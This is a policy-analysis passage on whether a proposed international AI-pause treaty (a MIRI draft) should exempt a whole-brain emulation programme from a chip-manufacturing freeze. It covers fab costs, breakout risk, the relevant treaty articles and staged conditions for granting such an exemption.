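Scher and colleagues suggest two stronger safeguards in their notes on countries that leave the agreement. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in large clusters, so that either government could permanently shut down the other's chips. Countries could also put important machines in a third country, which could seize or destroy them if a member withdrew. The draft does not require either measure, but both would suit a single emulation machine. A kill switch would also stop any emulated person running on the machine, so the operators would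 need to keep a saved copy elsewhere.

These safeguards protect against misuse of the machine, but they would not stop other people from making more chips with a new manufacturing method that its builders had developed.

### Why chips for one customer would be expensive

Before a company can sell the first chip from a new process node, it has to develop the process, build or refit a fab and design the chip. Each chip then has to cover part of those fixed costs:

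cost per chip = cost of making one more chip + (fixed costs ÷ number of chips made)

A company that sells tens of millions of phones can spread the fixed costs across all of them, but an emulation programme may need fewer than 100,000 chips. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes a 2012 remark that only the highest-volume products would use the most advanced technology.

The fixed costs have risen steeply. According to the essay, a fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. In 2017, the head of chip maker GlobalFoundries estimated that a 5-nanometre fab would cost $14–18 billion. The essay puts the cost of TSMC's 1-nanometre node, due in 2028, at more than $32 billion.

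Suppose a new fab costs $32 billion and makes chips that are twice as good as an H100 in every respect. Before fixed costs, each chip costs $31,250, the same as an H100. The next table compares the new chips with frozen H100s.

| Emulation | Cost with frozen H100s | Cost with a new fab | Fixed cost per new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple spiking model | $2.7 billion | $33 billion | $744,000 |
| Electrophysiology at normal speed | $316 billion | $190 billion | $6,400 |

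The new fab would multiply the cost of the spiking model by twelve, so a sensible programme would buy old chips instead. For electrophysiology, the fab would save $126 billion. It would break even for a programme that would otherwise have to spend $64 billion on H100s. High fixed costs would therefore discourage a small programme with little need for better chips, but not a very large one that needs them badly. The large programme's order would also make each improved chip fairly cheap, even with only one buyer.

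The true fixed costs would probably be higher. The chip industry spent about $30 billion on research in 2009, and customers worldwide paid for it through the prices of ordinary products. Under a freeze, an emulation programme would have to pay for most of the relevant research itself. But it might upgrade an existing fab instead of building one. Intel spent about $2.5 billion on one such upgrade around 2010, although upgrades to newer nodes presumably cost far more.

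A chip made for a single customer would also have a short production run, which gives manufacturers little practice at making it. The builders of an early computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in the 1940s found that a cheap, mass-produced vacuum tube was often more reliable than premium tubes made for long life, and they used it for 1,979 of the machine's 3,474 tubes. IBM had set up its own plant to make special computer tubes at much higher cost.

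Mass-market companies can also sell imperfect chips to less demanding customers. The PlayStation 3's processor had eight cores, but Sony shipped it with only seven working because so few chips were made without a fault. An emulation programme would have to find a use for its own faulty chips or throw them away.

The fab would also have very little work. The world's stock of AI chips grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the TSMC process that makes most of them. At that rate, one plant could fill an order for 86,000 H100-equivalents in about a week. Its owner would have an idle factory worth tens of billions of dollars and a strong reason to ask for more customers. A government that had paid for the fab might feel the same pressure. If it gave in, chips developed for emulation would become available to everyone.

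Designing a new chip for an existing node is much cheaper than building a new fab. *Slowing Moore's Law* cites a 2012 estimate of $200–500 million to design a complex 14-nanometre chip, plus $20–50 million for each corrected version. Even a $500 million design would add only about $5,800 per chip if spread over 86,000 chips. It would pay for itself if it halved the number of chips the spiking model needed. Governments therefore can't rely on cost to stop an emulation programme from designing better chips, and would have to decide whether to prohibit it by law.

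### What would outlast the programme

Chips would stay expensive only while the emulation programme was the only buyer. Once it had paid the $32 billion for a new process and a working fab, an AI company could buy chips for little more than they cost to make. Nobody would have to repeat that spending if the pause collapsed.

Better chips would also shorten breakout time. If an exempt fab made as many chips per month as a fab making H100s, but each chip was ten times as fast, it could equip a secret project in a tenth of the time.

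Article XV of the MIRI draft would require a withdrawing country, during its notice period, to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and other dangerous assets, such as advanced chip-making equipment. But the country would keep its engineers, and it might also refuse to cooperate. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons to continue its nuclear programme, and sanctions did not stop it.

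Chip-making knowledge may be harder to take elsewhere than this suggests. A new process depends on thousands of people at many companies, and no single employee understands all of it. If governments closed the fab and its staff moved to other work, recovering the lost knowledge might take years. A chip design is easier to copy because it consists largely of computer files, although a thief would still need a suitable fab to make the chip.

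Scher and colleagues describe the International Science and Technology Center, which began work in 1994 and gave former Soviet nuclear researchers peaceful jobs so that they would not help other countries build weapons. An emulation programme could similarly give its chip engineers other work after the machine was finished. This would cost far less than the chips, but the engineers would still know how to make them.

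### What the MIRI draft would allow

The draft contains no exemption for emulation, and several of its definitions would probably cover emulations. Article II defines AI as a computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, and a working emulation of a person would do all of these. Article II also defines a training run as any process that optimises an AI's parameters, such as the strengths of its connections, by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Fitting a brain model to recordings would often count as a training run.

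Officials might even count an emulated person's everyday learning as training. A spiking emulation running at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would then need approval in less than three hours and reach the threshold for a ban in less than twelve days. A person who had to stop forming memories at that point could not do much research. Negotiators would need to specify that ordinary learning by an approved emulation is not a training run, or exempt such learning from the limits.

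Article IV offers a way to do this by letting the Coalition Technical Body exempt safety tests, medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. Exempt training runs can exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, but either the American or the Chinese government can veto an exemption. Emulation researchers would also need approval for their methods, because training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an official list.

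An exemption under Article IV covers training but does not permit anyone to develop better chips. The draft's optional production ceiling already allows "modest expansion for approved applications", which would mean making more chips of the frozen kind. The 86,000 chips for a spiking model might qualify as modest, but ten million could not.

Better chips would require changing the research limits in Article VIII. That article encourages AI research for particular uses, such as drug discovery and task-specific robots, as long as the research does not advance general cognitive ability. It has no similar exception for chip research. Officials could move a chip project from the banned category to the controlled one through the procedure in Article III, or the Executive Council could amend the agreement under Article XIV. Washington or Beijing could block either change.

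A neuron-only chip might not need this permission. Article VIII restricts faster or more efficient AI chips, and the designers could argue that a chip unable to run today's AI well is not an AI chip. But Article II also counts hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, and it appears to treat an emulation as a form of AI. Scher and colleagues leave the exact definition to a later annex, whose negotiators could permit neuron-only chips or rule them out without changing the main text.

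H100-equivalents would also be a poor measure for a neuron-only chip, which might have huge memory but few multiplying circuits. Inspectors would need a second measure, perhaps the number of neurons and synapses a chip can update each second.

An exemption for chips would also be of little use if governments restricted brain mapping. The draft agreement does not ban connectomics, but Scher and colleagues' notes on Article VIII list it with brain-inspired AI and other approaches that the agreement might restrict later. Governments could restrict it only if it seemed likely to lead to superintelligence, but progress towards emulation might persuade officials that it would. The Director-General could then extend the limits immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The restriction would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

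Connectomics may deserve more lenient treatment than other brain research, because building brain-inspired AI would require knowing how connections change during learning, which a wiring map does not show. A programme that published its maps but kept its findings about learning secret would help AI developers less. It would still need some of those findings, since a human emulation that cannot learn is of little use.

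### Whether better chips would be worth the risk

Suppose scientists have scanned a human brain and shown that a faithful emulation needs 10,000 compartments per neuron. Running it at normal speed would take about ten million H100s, half the world's present stock. The pause has already lasted fifteen years, and some governments want to leave. An exemption for better chips could determine whether anyone finishes the emulation before the pause collapses. One closely watched fab would be far easier to inspect than a world in which every company can improve its chips. Refusing the exemption could remove one of the few ways to end the pause safely, even though the freeze was intended to protect the pause.

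The nuclear non-proliferation treaty is also a precedent for allowing a dangerous technology under inspection. It permits peaceful uses, and international inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for those purposes. An emulation exemption could work similarly, though the precedent is only partly reassuring, since North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after joining the treaty.

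Opponents can make the strong reply that a freeze is partly meant to leave only old chips if the pause fails, and an exemption would mean that at least one government had better chips then. The United States and China would each fear that the other might seize a shared machine, and could demand separate programmes. Medical researchers and climate scientists would ask for the new chips too, some with good reasons, and every extra customer would bring the price down.

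Even if the programme failed, AI developers could use what its researchers had learned from emulating parts of a brain. If researchers use machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge, they may end up with a capable system that doesn't think like the person they scanned. Keeping the work secret would be difficult with thousands of staff. AI developers already want this knowledge. One company, Flourish, has reportedly raised $500 million and is collecting brain data to help find the brain's core algorithm.

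For a simple spiking model, the opponents clearly have the better case, because existing chips are enough and a new fab would waste money. The choice is harder for electrophysiology. Making ten million more H100s would produce no new manufacturing knowledge, but it would increase the world's stock by half and create a machine that could reach the training cap in minutes. Neuron-only chips made on an existing node look safer at that scale, because they would be less useful for today's AI and would leave behind designs rather than a new way to make every kind of chip.

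A new process node would be much harder to justify. In the example above, a new fab saved $126 billion on an electrophysiological model, but governments that believe superintelligence could kill everyone might reasonably pay that much to keep chip making frozen. They might accept the risk of a new node if the emulation were impossible without one and everything else were ready.

### Waiting until the science is ready

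Governments could postpone any exemption for better chips until scientists can scan a human brain and have working neuron models. Until then, nobody will know whether emulation needs thousands of chips or millions. Meanwhile, researchers can do most of the early work on small brains with existing machines. If simple neuron models are enough, the programme may never need an exemption.

Waiting would also allow a more restrictive design, because engineers who know which neuron model the chip must run can leave out almost everything else, including circuits that would help with AI. The new knowledge would also come later, so a government would have fewer years to misuse it before the emulation was finished.

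The main drawback is delay. Hundreds of engineers spent five years on Intel's Pentium 4, which had 42 million transistors. If a neuron-only chip took as long, and work on it began only after the neuroscience was finished, emulation might arrive five years later than if the engineers had started early. Developing a new process node could take longer. At its recent pace, the whole chip industry would need about nine years to bring emulation at the electrophysiology level within a $10 billion budget, and a single programme would probably progress more slowly.

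Skills would also fade during a long freeze. After twenty years, many of the people who had developed new process nodes would have retired, and their successors would only have run old ones. Governments could keep a few small teams working on neuron-only designs, under supervision and without building the chips. This would shorten the delay but also preserve some of the expertise that a freeze is supposed to let fade. The loss of skills might give the programme a reason to ask for an early start on a new process node, but it also makes the freeze harder to break.

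The exemption would need clear conditions, or researchers and chip companies would have an incentive to declare the science ready too soon. Governments could require an emulation of a small animal, and later of a mouse, that correctly predicts behaviour its builders did not use to fit it. They could also require that independent teams agree on how much detail a human emulation needs, and that researchers show the scanning method works on a large piece of human brain. The MIRI draft provides for a conference every three years to review the agreement, where governments could examine the evidence.

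Governments could then grant permission in steps. They would first give the programme existing chips, which it could use for research on small brains without any change to the freeze. If tests showed that a model of a human brain needed more than these chips, governments could raise the production ceiling or allow a neuron-only chip on an existing node, whichever added less to the danger of breakout. They would consider a new process node only if a validated model could not run any other way. At each step, they could withdraw permission if the programme missed its targets, but by then its engineers might already have learned how to make better chips.
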